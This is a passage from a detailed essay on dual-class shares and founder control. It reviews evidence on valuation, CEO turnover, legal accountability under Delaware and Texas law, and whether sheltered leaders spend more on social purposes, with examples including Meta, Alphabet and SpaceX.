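In the model, the founder's effort rises in proportion to his reward, so he works 20% harder and the company produces 20% more cash. Shareholders get 87.5% of that larger amount, so their stock is worth 5% more than it would be with equal votes. The benefits he takes are still small at that point. If they approach their limit at 5% a year, and investors' required return exceeds the company's growth rate by five percentage points, the premium disappears after about eight years and the stock eventually sells at a 10% discount.

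Two other findings support this account. The gains in q were concentrated in industries with specialized equipment and workers, where a founder's work is hardest to use elsewhere. When sales were weak, mature dual-class companies also adjusted their investment to their prospects less than mature single-class companies did. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to cut what a founder has built. A founder who kept building data centers or paying for safety research after demand had weakened would fit this pattern.

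The evidence on unification is less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that q fell at companies that unified, relative to companies that kept unequal votes, and recovered after about five years. Cremers and colleagues found that q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of unification, but they didn't compare this with the change at other companies that year. Stock price reactions to unification announcements were 5.2 percentage points better for mature companies than for young ones.

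### Sought-after companies get better terms

All these comparisons have to deal with selection, because companies with dual-class shares may have been different from the start. Suppose two companies each have $1 billion of assets. Investors compete for shares in the first and value it at $4 billion. Its founder could easily raise money privately, so she insists on ten-vote shares and gets them. The second attracts less interest. Investors value it at $2 billion and refuse to accept unequal votes.

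A researcher who compares the two companies finds a q of 4 with founder control and 2 without it. But if the first company would have been worth $4.2 billion with equal votes, founder control has cost its shareholders $200 million, even though the comparison shows a $2 billion advantage. If competitors copy the company's product over the next seven years and its q falls to 2, the premium will also seem to fade with age, even if the founder has done nothing differently.

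There is good evidence that founders bargain for more votes when they have less need of public investors. According to Adams and Ferreira, Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder control was more common when private investors had more money available. It also became more common after 2006 among software and internet companies, which needed less capital once they could rent cloud computing.

Cremers and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the companies in each pair looked alike and that their sales afterward grew at nearly the same rate, 41.9% a year for the dual-class companies and 39.9% for their matches. This counts against the idea that investors paid more because they correctly foresaw faster growth. It doesn't rule out that investors were too enthusiastic about charismatic young founders, which would be expected to produce a premium without extra sales growth. The researchers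 answer that enthusiasm alone can't explain why companies with a growing wedge lost the most value. That is a fair reply about the later discount, but it leaves the cause of the early premium in doubt.

Kim and colleagues have a better defense because they compare each company with its own past. Before the change in structure, q was moving the same way at companies about to adopt dual-class shares as at those that weren't. In a separate test, they used a difference in stock exchange rules. Until 1986, the New York Stock Exchange required one vote per share, while the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq allowed companies to switch to dual-class shares. They compared 22 companies that switched on those two exchanges with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Five to eleven quarters later, q was about 0.28 higher at the companies that had switched.

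This makes selection less likely but doesn't exclude it. A founder who knows that a promising product is on the way may ask for more votes before investors hear about it, and the product, rather than the votes, would then raise both q and patents. Kim and colleagues argue that selection should have led to less innovation at dual-class companies, not more. But their argument considers companies that differ in one respect at a time, and real companies differ in many. The adopters they studied were also already listed, and many adopted dual-class shares during the takeover wave of the 1980s, whereas Google, Facebook and SpaceX arranged their founders' votes before listing.

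### When Belgium abolished unequal votes

The cleanest test would be to abolish dual-class shares at every company at once, whether or not the company wanted to keep them. Belgium's parliament did this in 1934. Dual-class companies had made up half the value of the Belgian stock market in 1930. Before the ban, the exchange had tried to embarrass them by printing asterisks next to their names, one for companies that had unequal votes from their incorporation and two for those that had adopted them later.

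According to Adams and Ferreira, Moortgat and colleagues (2025) studied how share prices responded. Shares in companies that had started with unequal votes did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly when parliament abolished unequal votes. Shares in companies that had later adopted unequal votes fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on the abolition. Investors seem to have thought that unequal votes did little harm, and perhaps some good, in companies that had them from the start.

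Shareholders in the first group knew the terms when they bought. Most of those in the second group bought shares in companies that later reduced their voting power, which American exchanges no longer allow. By this reasoning, Meta and Alphabet are closer to the first group, so the Belgian results give little support to the claim that abolishing their founders' votes would raise their stock's value.

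The test can mistake other news for an effect of the law, because a law affects every company on the same days. Adams and Ferreira say the study doesn't correct for this. They also caution that early and late adopters may not correspond to young and mature companies. The results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that companies gained value after adopting the structure later in life. Belgium's late adopters may have been mostly mature companies, which would reconcile the two results, but nobody has shown this.

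Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the question. Bessler and Vendrasco's *Dual Class Shares in Europe* (2019) covers 13 countries from 1994 to 2016 and finds no general discount. Newly listed dual-class companies had lower valuations than single-class ones but were more profitable, which is almost the reverse of what Cremers and colleagues found in their American pairs.

Adams and Ferreira first surveyed this research in 2008 and judged that it did not show that unequal voting rights destroy shareholder value. In September 2026 they concluded that the evidence on value "remains inconclusive." That seems right for the average effect of dual-class shares. The fading premium is better established, because it appears in two large American data sets and in studies that use different methods. Researchers still dispute its cause and whether it applies to founders who are older or much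 richer than most in the samples.

### What a share price leaves out

Page and Brin told investors that freedom from short-term pressure would make Google's shares more valuable in the long run. Valuation is a fair test of this kind of claim. The early premium gives it some support, at least for young founders, but the later discount counts against it.

Tobin's q is a poor test of whether founder control serves a mission, because a share price reflects only what shareholders expect to receive. Suppose an AI company has $50 billion of assets, no debt and a q of 4, and its founder gives up $10 billion of future profit to prevent harm to people outside the company. Its q falls to 3.8. A foolish acquisition that wasted $10 billion would lower q by the same amount. Cremers and colleagues found a discount of about 0.2 at older dual-class companies, but their figures don't show how much of it came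 from waste and how much from profit given up to benefit others.

The more detailed measures have the same limitation. A discount on a company's cash doesn't show what investors expect the founder to spend it on. Patent citations can show that a company invents more, but they don't distinguish dangerous inventions from others or reflect decisions not to release something.

A founder's commitment to a cause may even make his control better for investors. Kim and colleagues suggest that private benefits involve little waste when the founder is altruistic. In the earlier example, a dollar taken from the company was worth 65 cents to the founder. If he values it at 90 cents because he spends it on a cause he loves, his reward for creating a dollar of value rises from 30 cents to 33. He then works even harder, and shareholders' initial premium rises from 5% to 16%. This argument applies to a founder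 who wants a bigger company so that he can do more good with it, but not to one whose cause requires the company to grow more slowly.

Some investors also pay for a company's mission. Adams and Ferreira quote a SpaceX shareholder who told Bloomberg he was "willing to overpay" to be part of the company. Others dislike Musk enough that a fund manager now offers funds that exclude his companies. If enough investors feel strongly, a company's q will partly measure its founder's popularity.

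A low valuation could still limit a mission by making it more expensive to raise money, but a discount of this size wouldn't limit it much. The AI company with a q of 4 is worth $200 billion. To raise $20 billion, it would have to sell new shares amounting to 9.1% of the enlarged company, or 9.5% with a q of 3.8.

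## Can a controlling founder be removed or held to account?

Dual-class companies dismiss their chief executives about as often as other companies do, according to research on how long chief executives last after an IPO. Researchers were testing critics' claim that dual-class shares let founders keep their jobs however badly they perform. But few of the chief executives studied held a majority of the votes, so the research doesn't show whether anyone could make Zuckerberg or Musk leave.

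### How often chief executives go

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, studied venture-backed American companies that listed between 2002 and 2020. They matched each of 79 dual-class companies with two single-class companies of similar size, industry and listing date, and followed all 237 until July 2025.

| | Dual-class companies | Single-class companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
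| Median time in the job after the IPO | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Left because the company was sold, liquidated or delisted | 16% | 32% |
| Resigned or were dismissed | 38% | 39% |
| Estimated share of departures due to poor performance | 66% | 59% |

Chief executives lasted longer at dual-class companies mainly because fewer of those companies were sold. Resignations and dismissals were equally common in both groups.

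The last row is an estimate because companies often hide why a chief executive left. Aran and colleagues assumed that chief executives never lose their jobs for poor performance when their company's stock performs in the top fifth. About 4% of this group left each year, presumably for other reasons. In the bottom fifth, about 18% left. If 4% of the bottom group would have left anyway, about 15% of the rest must have lost their jobs because of poor performance.

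This is good evidence that dual-class shares don't protect chief executives completely, but weak evidence that they offer no protection, because the sample is small. The margin of error for the seven-point gap in the last row runs from 46 points lower to 56 points higher.

In Adams and Ferreira's larger database of IPOs since 2000, among companies still in the data seven years after listing, 75% of founder chief executives at dual-class companies were still in the job, against 67% at single-class companies. This seems to conflict with their finding that the founders who had been replaced lasted an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at single-class companies.

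The seven-year figure omits companies that were acquired or failed. The average omits founders who are still in charge, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose ten founders take companies public in 2020, two leave in 2022, and the other eight are still there in 2025. The average completed tenure is two years, even though most of the founders have already lasted five. Censoring distorts the dual-class average more because more of those companies listed recently. When Adams and Ferreira excluded IPOs after 2015, they found that chief executives lasted longer at the dual-class companies.

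They then used survival analysis, which includes people still in the job by calculating each year's departure rate among those who remain. Over the first ten years, founder chief executives served an estimated seven weeks or so longer at dual-class companies than at single-class ones, with a margin of error from six months less to nine months more. Founders at both kinds of company served 1.1 years longer than other chief executives. This agrees with Aran and colleagues' finding on resignations and dismissals, since companies that are sold drop out of the Adams and Ferreira data and their sales don't count as replacements.

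In an earlier study of companies that listed in the 1990s, however, Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter concluded that dual-class shares substantially weaken the link between a company's performance and its leader's tenure, although the lower turnover they found could have been due to chance. Most dual-class companies of that period had no venture capital backing. In the newer sample, venture investors held an average of 37% of the votes at dual-class companies just after the IPO, compared with the chief executive's 26%, and turnover was higher where venture investors held more of the votes. That check presumably weakens as they sell their shares.

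### Founders with a majority are rare in the data

Of the 79 dual-class chief executives, 30 (38%) later resigned or were dismissed, compared with 39% at single-class companies. But only 11 of the 79 had a majority of the votes after the IPO. If none of those 11 had left, the rate among the other 68 would be 44%, still not far from the single-class rate. The overall rates could therefore be this similar even if founders with a majority never left. Aran and colleagues estimated lower turnover where the chief executive had more votes, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

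Adams and Ferreira found 21 founders still running dual-class companies 11 years after the IPO, and eight after 15 years. They suggest that a few extreme examples have created the impression that such founders stay indefinitely. They may be right about the typical company, but Zuckerberg is one of the extreme examples, now in his fifteenth year as head of a listed company.

A founder can also step down as chief executive and keep control. When Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders held shares with 20 votes each, which gave them about 48% of all votes. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that they would rule as "supreme monarchs in perpetuity." In 2023 one of the founders, Logan Green, handed the chief executive job to an outsider and became chair. A study of CEO turnover would count that as a departure. Larry Page likewise stopped running Alphabet in 2019, but he and Brin can still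 replace its board.

A founder with a majority of the votes can be pressured into leaving when the company needs money. Adam Neumann controlled the office company WeWork, but he resigned as chief executive in 2019 after investors balked at its planned IPO and the company began to run short of cash. Musk faced no such pressure when SpaceX raised money in 2026. Aran and Pollman (2024) studied the forces that push founders out and accept that these have limited effect against voting control.

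Share prices suggest that some departures at dual-class companies come late. Aran and colleagues found that the stock tended to rise when a dual-class company announced a resignation or dismissal, and to fall or stay flat when a single-class company did. Extra votes may make replacement harder, so that it happens only when the expected benefit is large. The difference was only marginally significant, and investors may have undervalued what the founder was trying to do.

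### Why separating votes from equity could ease a handover

A founder who is willing to hand control to someone better does not have to be forced out. In 2015 the economists Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner argued that separating votes from cash-flow rights makes such a handover easier.

Suppose a founder owns 60% of a single-class company. The company is worth either $60 billion or $100 billion under her management, with equal odds, and only she knows which. A rival would make it worth $110 billion, so he should take over either way, but he must buy her stake to do so. If his offer values the company at $100 billion, she will always accept, and he will gain 60% of $10 billion, or $6 billion. If it values the company at just over $60 billion, she will accept only half the time, but he will gain nearly $30 billion when she does, or about $15 billion on average. He therefore makes the lower offer,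 and if the company is worth $100 billion under her, she refuses and stays in control even though he would manage it better.

If votes could be transferred separately from shares, the founder could give the rival her votes and keep her shares. Her stake would rise to $66 billion from either $36 billion or $60 billion, so she would agree either way, and they wouldn't need to settle on a price. This works even if the rival's ability is also private information. Neither has a reason to lie about how well they would run the company, because lying would only put the wrong person in charge of their own investment.

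The argument assumes that the founder gets no private benefits from control. Suppose she does, and the company is worth $100 billion under her but would be worth $110 billion under a successor. With a 60% stake, she would gain $6 billion by handing over control, so she will refuse if being in charge is worth more than that to her. With a 13% stake, she would gain only $1.3 billion. Separating votes from equity makes the bargain simpler, but a founder who has sold most of her equity has less reason to make it.

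A controller with very little equity might abuse the position, so Ferreira and his co-authors use a fuller version of the model in which whoever is in charge must own a minimum stake. Some shares must then change hands, and the deal can fail again if the founder owns too much. The best arrangement in that version compensates the departing founder with company stock.

The votes also have to be transferable, and charters usually prevent that. According to SpaceX's prospectus, a Class B share generally loses its extra votes if Musk sells it or signs away the right to vote it, with exceptions mainly for family, trusts and charities. He could keep his votes and appoint a better chief executive, but he could then dismiss that person.

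The evidence is mixed on whether dual-class shares make a change of control less likely. Adams and Ferreira cite a study by Bauguess and colleagues in which control became more likely to change hands after insiders reduced their cash-flow rights but kept their votes. But in a study by Aran and colleagues, dual-class companies were far less likely to be acquired than single-class ones. Aran and colleagues suggest that founders resist a sale more than a resignation because a sale takes away their high-vote stock as well as their job. Companies that hoped to be bought may also have been more likely to list with a single class of shares.

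### SpaceX's dismissal terms

Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he could then use his votes to replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Only holders of Class B stock can remove him, and he owns nearly all of it. BeInCrypto's *$1.75 Trillion SpaceX IPO Hardwires Elon Musk As Single-Point Founder Risk* reports that Lucian Bebchuk called this arrangement "not common." A board with the power to dismiss a founder can at least force him to reverse its decision publicly, in front of staff and lenders.

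Musk could keep this protection with roughly 3% of the company. Based on the ownership table in SpaceX's prospectus, other people hold only about 384 million Class B shares, so he would still have most of the Class B votes if he kept slightly more than that number and sold the rest of his stake. He would lose his majority in votes of all shareholders together, but he could still elect most of the directors and block his own dismissal. With ordinary ten-vote shares, a founder needs about 9% of the equity to keep control.

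Regulators can sometimes remove a leader when shareholders can't. Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla in 2018 to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission case over his statements about taking the company private.

### What shareholders can sue over

Shareholders who can't remove a founder can still sue. Under Delaware law, directors and officers owe duties of care and loyalty, and a controlling shareholder may not use the company to enrich himself at other shareholders' expense. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly, on reasonable information and without a personal interest. They have traditionally been much stricter when a controller was on both sides of a deal, requiring proof that the terms and process were fair.

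The most prominent recent test began in 2018, when Meta shareholders sued the company's directors after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. According to *Facebook Derivative Litigation*, a page by Berman Tabacco, one of the law firms that brought the case, the shareholders accused the directors of failing to prevent the misuse of data and violating an earlier privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They also said the board had overpaid in a $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

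The shareholders sought at least $7 billion. The case went to trial in July 2025, the first time failed-oversight claims of this kind had reached trial in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The two sides settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. The directors agreed to a $190 million payment and to changes in privacy oversight and whistleblower protections. Their insurers covered the payment, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

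The recovery was one of the largest in a Delaware derivative suit, but it was less than one day of Meta's operating profit in 2025. Shareholders were able to bring a controlling founder to trial, but the suit provided little evidence that he would have to pay if he lost, or that anyone could remove him.

### Weaker limits in Delaware and Texas

SB 21, the Delaware law that made a controller's deals easier to approve, took effect four months before the Meta trial. Most such deals now avoid strict review if either independent directors or the other shareholders approve them, whereas companies previously needed both approvals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Once a deal has the required approval, courts can't block it or award damages for breach of duty, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). These rules cover earlier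 deals too, unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025. The law also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

Bebchuk and Kastiel expect controllers to take advantage of this in several ways. A founder could have the company issue non-voting shares so that he can sell stock without losing votes, as Facebook planned to do until a lawsuit stopped it in 2017. He could take a huge pay package, or move the company to a state with even looser rules. He could also remove a sunset clause before it takes effect. They reviewed the charters with such clauses and found that most don't require public investors to approve a change.

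They also estimated that SB 21 had cut Delaware's score on a 0-to-1 index of protection against self-dealing from at least 0.75 to 0.5. Fisch objected that research on self-dealing outside the United States mainly involves companies without dual-class shares. Pacces (2026), in *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*, is less critical of the law because Delaware courts can still act against controllers who abuse the new procedures.

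Share prices give the critics some support. In *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, Khoo and Tallarita (2025) concluded that the stock market's reaction to SB 21 suggested the law had harmed investors in controlled and dual-class companies. That reaction reflects what investors feared, which may differ from what controllers go on to do.

Texas law gives SpaceX further protection. A shareholder must prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law, so carelessness isn't enough even if it causes large losses. SpaceX's 3% ownership minimum for derivative suits may also hold up in court, since a federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company.

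Antonio Gracias, a director whose investment funds hold about 3.8% of SpaceX, is the only holder in the company's ownership table besides Musk with more than 3%. His firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts that call for about $20 billion in payments, and a derivative suit might challenge this kind of deal. Other investors could combine their holdings to reach 3%, but they would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of stock.

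The same 3% minimum applies to shareholder proposals, and the proposer must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since Musk has more than 80%, nobody can meet that second condition without asking for his support.

### Suing over neglected safety

If a founder releases an AI model over the objections of the company's safety staff, a Delaware court would probably defer to it as a business decision, provided the release is legal and the board considered the warnings. The same deference would protect a founder who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons.

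Shareholders would have a better case if the board had no system for learning about dangers, or knew of serious violations and ignored them. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar claim might work against directors of an AI company who never asked for reports on dangerous behavior in its models. It would be harder to win against directors who read the reports and accepted the risk.

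A specific legal duty would also make it easier to hold a founder to account. The Meta plaintiffs could point to the company's agreement with the FTC. If a statute required certain safety tests, a founder who knowingly skipped them could be sued even in Texas, provided shareholders with enough stock were willing to sue. SB 21's protections for approved deals wouldn't cover such a decision unless the founder also had a personal interest in it. SB 21's limits on inspecting records would still make a suit harder, because shareholders need internal documents to show what the board knew. The Meta plaintiffs went to court to get such records.

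Even a successful derivative suit recovers only the company's losses. If an unsafe release made money and the harm fell on outsiders who never collected damages, shareholders would have little to recover. Any suit would also come after the release and could take years to resolve. The Meta plaintiffs filed in April 2018, and the court approved their settlement in April 2026.

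## Do leaders sheltered from shareholders spend more on social purposes?

A founder who cares about social causes should become more generous as he sells stock, provided he keeps his votes, because other shareholders then pay more of the cost. Most studies of dual-class companies instead find worse social records where insiders have many votes and little equity. But these studies rely on social ratings, the scores commercial analysts give companies for how they treat workers, communities and the environment. The ratings miss a lot, and studies that don't use them have less consistent results.

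### Why shelter could raise or lower spending

*Control Rights and Corporate Sustainability Around the World* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2018) applies a framework by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole to environmental spending, which usually costs money now and brings benefits later. In this framework, how much a company spends depends on how short-sighted its insiders are and on whether insiders or outside investors get more personal satisfaction from a cleaner environment. Giving outsiders more power reduces the spending only if insiders are patient and care more about the environment than outsiders do. Otherwise outsiders push for more, because they care more or because they see a good investment that insiders are too impatient to make.

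Defenders of founder control count on insiders to be patient and to care about social purposes. Stein's model gives some reason to expect patience, since a founder who can't lose his job has less need to prop up current earnings. But Dyck and colleagues argue that controlling families can still be short-sighted, because they take their private benefits out of current cash and environmental spending leaves less to take.

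A sheltered leader might also avoid effort. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A leader who wanted a quiet life would put off difficult decisions and spend money to prevent complaints, perhaps by raising wages.

### Ratings of dual-class companies

Hettler, Forst and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that dual-class companies had lower social ratings when the gap between insiders' control and their economic stake was wider. The difference was mainly in the treatment of employees and communities, and it was smaller at companies with plenty of money. Ratings were also lower where executives earned more. The researchers concluded that entrenched insiders appear to cut social spending to keep money available for themselves, unless there is enough for both. The pay result fits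 that explanation, but a weak board could also allow both high pay and poor treatment of workers, even if no one cut spending on workers to fund the pay.

The environmental record looks similar. *Is Insider Control Good for Environmental Performance?* (2018) found that dual-class companies had worse environmental performance on average than single-class ones, and that the gap came from companies whose insiders had many votes relative to their equity. Small increases in insiders' voting control were associated with better performance, and only larger increases were associated with worse performance. *CSR Performance* (Cullinan, Mahoney and Thorne, 2020) also found lower social ratings at dual-class companies.

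French research helps separate the effect of extra votes from the effect of having a controlling owner. Brahem, Depoers and Lakhal found that family control generally went with better social ratings at French listed companies, but that families whose control exceeded their ownership did less. Zouaoui also reported significantly lower ratings at French companies where control exceeded ownership. If the same holds in the United States, the large gaps between the founders' voting power and their ownership at Meta and Alphabet are a worse sign than founder control itself.

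A company's age also matters. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages*, studied American listed companies from 1991 to 2018. Young dual-class companies put fewer resources into social programs than young single-class companies, while mature dual-class companies had better social records than mature single-class ones.

This fits poorly with the view that founders are most devoted to a mission at the start and lose their ideals later. It is also roughly the opposite of the pattern in the valuation premium, which fades as companies age. One possible explanation is that founders sell stock over time, so each dollar the company spends on social purposes costs them less. Zhang and colleagues also found higher chief executive pay at mature dual-class companies, which would be consistent with leaders becoming freer with other people's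 money in general.

But the wedge tends to grow with age too, and Hettler and colleagues linked a larger wedge to lower ratings. Spare cash might reconcile the two results, because mature companies often have more of it and the shortfall in ratings was smaller where money was plentiful. Or young founders may put their idealism into the product. Google's founders considered free access to information a duty to the world, but a rating agency might not have counted a better search engine as social spending.

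All these studies have the same selection problem as the research on valuations. A fast-growing software company, for example, may have dual-class shares because investors wanted its stock, and few community programs because it is focused on growth.

### What a social rating counts

American studies have often used ratings from KLD, a company whose scores later became part of the index provider MSCI's. According to Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, KLD's analysts searched public sources, such as records of strikes and environmental violations, and scored each company on community relations, products, the environment, employees and diversity. The scores rise with donations but cover much more.

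ASSET4, a competing set of ratings, had 70 items for the environment alone. One was whether a company's greenhouse gas emissions relative to sales were below the industry median. Its analysts relied on annual reports, sustainability reports, news and information from campaign groups. Dyck and colleagues (2018) point out that there is no obviously right way to weight so many items, and they used two weightings.

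Raters can disagree because they choose different items, measure them differently or weight them differently, and the weights alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company publishes little about its environmental policies but pollutes little, so it gets 20 points for policies and 80 for results. Another gets 90 for policies and 40 for results. The second company leads 75 to 38 if a rater gives policies 70% of the weight, but the first leads 62 to 55 if policies get only 30%.

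Using ASSET4 ratings for 3,487 companies outside the United States, Dyck and colleagues (2018) found that family-controlled companies scored 8% to 13% lower on the environment than companies with dispersed owners. *Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) also examined carbon emissions, in a later sample of 3,832 companies. It found that family-controlled companies had significantly worse ratings than widely held companies, but their emissions were no worse, and were better in some settings.

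A family that doesn't need to impress outside shareholders has less reason to publish policies and sustainability reports, so it could get a low rating without doing less for the environment. The same could be true of dual-class founders, which weakens every study that relies on ratings alone. Emissions are a better measure where companies report them. Researchers found a correlation of about 0.99 between five data providers' figures for reported emissions.

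### Controlling owners who care about the environment

The finding that family-controlled companies don't emit more has since changed. In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (2024, revised May 2026), Dyck, Lins and colleagues studied 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States, using emissions the companies themselves reported for 2023 and 2024. By then more than 80% of such companies reported a figure, up from 18% in 2010. In earlier years, data vendors filled the gaps with estimates based largely on size, industry and sales growth, which would hide any effect of the owner.

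The paper also measured what controlling families wanted, which the studies of dual-class companies did not. The researchers had an AI search tool look for public evidence of each family's environmental donations, advocacy, work with campaign groups, green investments and support for environmental policies. The tool scored each category out of ten, and the researchers told it to ignore the record of the company under study. Sweden's Wallenbergs, who control the network equipment maker Ericsson, scored 41 out of 50, while the two families behind the metals producer Korea Zinc scored 7.

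Companies controlled by families with low scores emitted about 25% more carbon than comparable widely held companies, while those controlled by families with high scores emitted about the same amount. So the owner's values made a difference, but even companies controlled by committed environmentalists did no better than widely held ones.

The result depended on the cost of cutting emissions. Dyck and colleagues treated further cuts as expensive in countries with strong climate policies, where companies had probably made the cheap ones already, and in industries where companies' own direct emissions matter most. There, family companies emitted roughly 20% to 50% more than widely held ones, whatever the family's values. Where cuts were probably cheap, the companies of families with high scores emitted 10% to 24% less. They call these cost results suggestive because they had to estimate costs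 for whole countries and industries instead of individual companies.

Public advocacy is also an imperfect sign of what a family would give up in private. Some families may talk about the environment to help their reputation, which would have raised their scores from the AI tool. That could partly explain why high scores didn't lead to lower emissions overall. Many of the families were also less entrenched than Zuckerberg, since a family qualified as in control if it was the largest shareholder with more than 20% of the shares, or sometimes only 10%. But the sample includes extreme cases, such as Canadian Utilities, where the Southern family has 97.3% of the votes and a 2.5% economic stake.

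### Higher wages and fewer new factories

Hired managers can also be sheltered from shareholders. Thirty American states passed "business combination" laws between 1985 and 1991. These laws made a hostile bidder who bought a large stake without the board's approval wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Such bidders often paid for takeovers by selling parts of the target, so the laws made many bids hard to finance.

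Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when the threat of a takeover recedes. A state's law protects the companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two New York factories, one owned by a Delaware corporation and the other by a California one, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the first had newly protected managers. The full data covered about 1,000 manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995.

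| What changed at protected companies | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Closures of old factories | Fewer |
| Openings of new factories | Fewer |
| Overall size and capital spending | No clear change |
| Productivity and return on capital | Down |

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that these managers avoided the trouble of opening and closing factories, and may have paid workers more to prevent conflict. In their view, the managers wanted neither to build empires nor to please shareholders. Productivity fell even though higher pay can raise it, so at least part of the raise counts as social spending. The largest raises went to white-collar staff, whom managers were more likely to deal with every day.

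This seems to contradict Hettler and colleagues, who found that companies treated employees worse where insiders had more excess control. The results may differ because founders often own more of their company than hired executives do. In the data that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, nine in ten chief executives of large American companies owned less than 5% of their company, so a raise for the staff cost them almost nothing personally, whereas a founder with a large stake would bear much more of the cost.

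The results on takeover laws are also disputed. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) examined studies that used these laws and argued that none of their results withstood closer scrutiny. If the laws did little to stop takeovers, they can't have done much to shelter managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite one study that found little evidence of fewer takeovers, but they also note that the stocks of protected companies fell by about 0.5% on average, so investors apparently expected some effect. The timing of the wage increases also supports their results. Production wages were hardly higher in the year before a law passed, but were 1.5% higher one year after and 1.9% higher from the second year on.

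Competition seems to limit the quiet life, because a manager with strong rivals can't be slack for long, even if shareholders can't remove him. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that wages, input costs and overhead rose after the laws only in industries with little competition.

### Gifts to the chief executive's favorite charities

Charity is the most obvious kind of social spending, and much of it follows the chief executive's interests. In *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, Masulis and Reza (2014) studied donations by Fortune 500 companies from 1997 to 2006. About two-thirds of the companies gave to charities connected with their chief executive. On average, these gifts cost more than the chief executive's use of the company jet and other perks combined. Companies gave more when the chief executive had more connections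 to charities, and less when the chief executive owned more of the stock.

Shareholders didn't seem to think the giving was good for business. A company's stock fell by an average of 0.87% over three days when it first disclosed donations linked to its executives or directors. An increase in donations from the median to the 75th percentile was associated with an 8.1-cent fall in the value investors put on an extra dollar of the company's cash, and the effect was more than twice as large where the board lacked independence. Gifts also overlapped with the charitable interests of independent directors 69% of the time. Masulis and Reza suspect that some chief executives use donations to win over the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

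Cheng and colleagues tested whether managers spend less company money on social causes when doing so costs them more personally. In 2003 the United States unexpectedly cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%, so executives who owned shares could keep more of any cash their companies paid out. Suppose a company can either pay out $1 million or spend it on a cause that the chief executive values at $30,000. The chief executive gains more from the payout if their after-tax share of it exceeds $30,000, and the tax cut made that more likely.

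| Chief executive's stake | Dividend he gives up before the tax cut | Dividend he gives up after it | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $650 | $850 | Spends on the cause both times |
| 4% | $26,000 | $34,000 | Stops spending after the cut |
| 40% | $260,000 | $340,000 | Pays the dividend both times |

If managers spend on causes for their own satisfaction, the tax cut should therefore have the largest effect at companies where executives own a moderate amount of stock. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern. By the end of 2004, KLD ratings at those companies had fallen by 0.22 standard deviations more than at companies where executives owned a lot of stock, and by 0.14 more than at companies where they owned little, though the second difference was only marginally significant. The published version, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023), reports that the moderate-ownership companies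 also gained more in value, as would be expected if the lost spending had been wasteful for shareholders.

A second test compared companies where shareholder proposals to improve governance narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A proposal that gets 51% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49%, so the two groups should be alike except that shareholders gained power in the first. Social ratings grew more slowly in that group, by about a third of a standard deviation in the year of the vote.

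These experiments support the prediction that leaders spend more on causes when others pay. But the experiments covered ordinary public companies, where few executives control the votes. A hired chief executive may also want community goodwill and friendly directors because he can be fired. A founder with a majority of the votes has less use for either, which might explain why dual-class companies don't get better ratings even though giving costs their founders little.

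### Investors who ask for more

Shareholders don't always want less social spending. In *Socially Responsible Firms*, Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog (2016) found more social spending at companies with fewer signs of managerial waste, such as little idle cash, executive pay tied to performance, and a small gap between the controlling shareholder's voting power and equity stake. In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, they add that companies with higher social ratings tended to have larger shareholder payouts and lower capital spending. They used an instrumental variable to argue that good governance causes the higher ratings, and found that companies with higher ratings tended to be worth more.

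In *Do institutional investors drive corporate social responsibility?*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2019) found that companies across 41 countries had better environmental and social performance when institutions such as pension funds owned more of their stock. Further tests suggested that the institutions caused some of the improvement. The institutions pushed harder after events that revealed a financial benefit from such performance.

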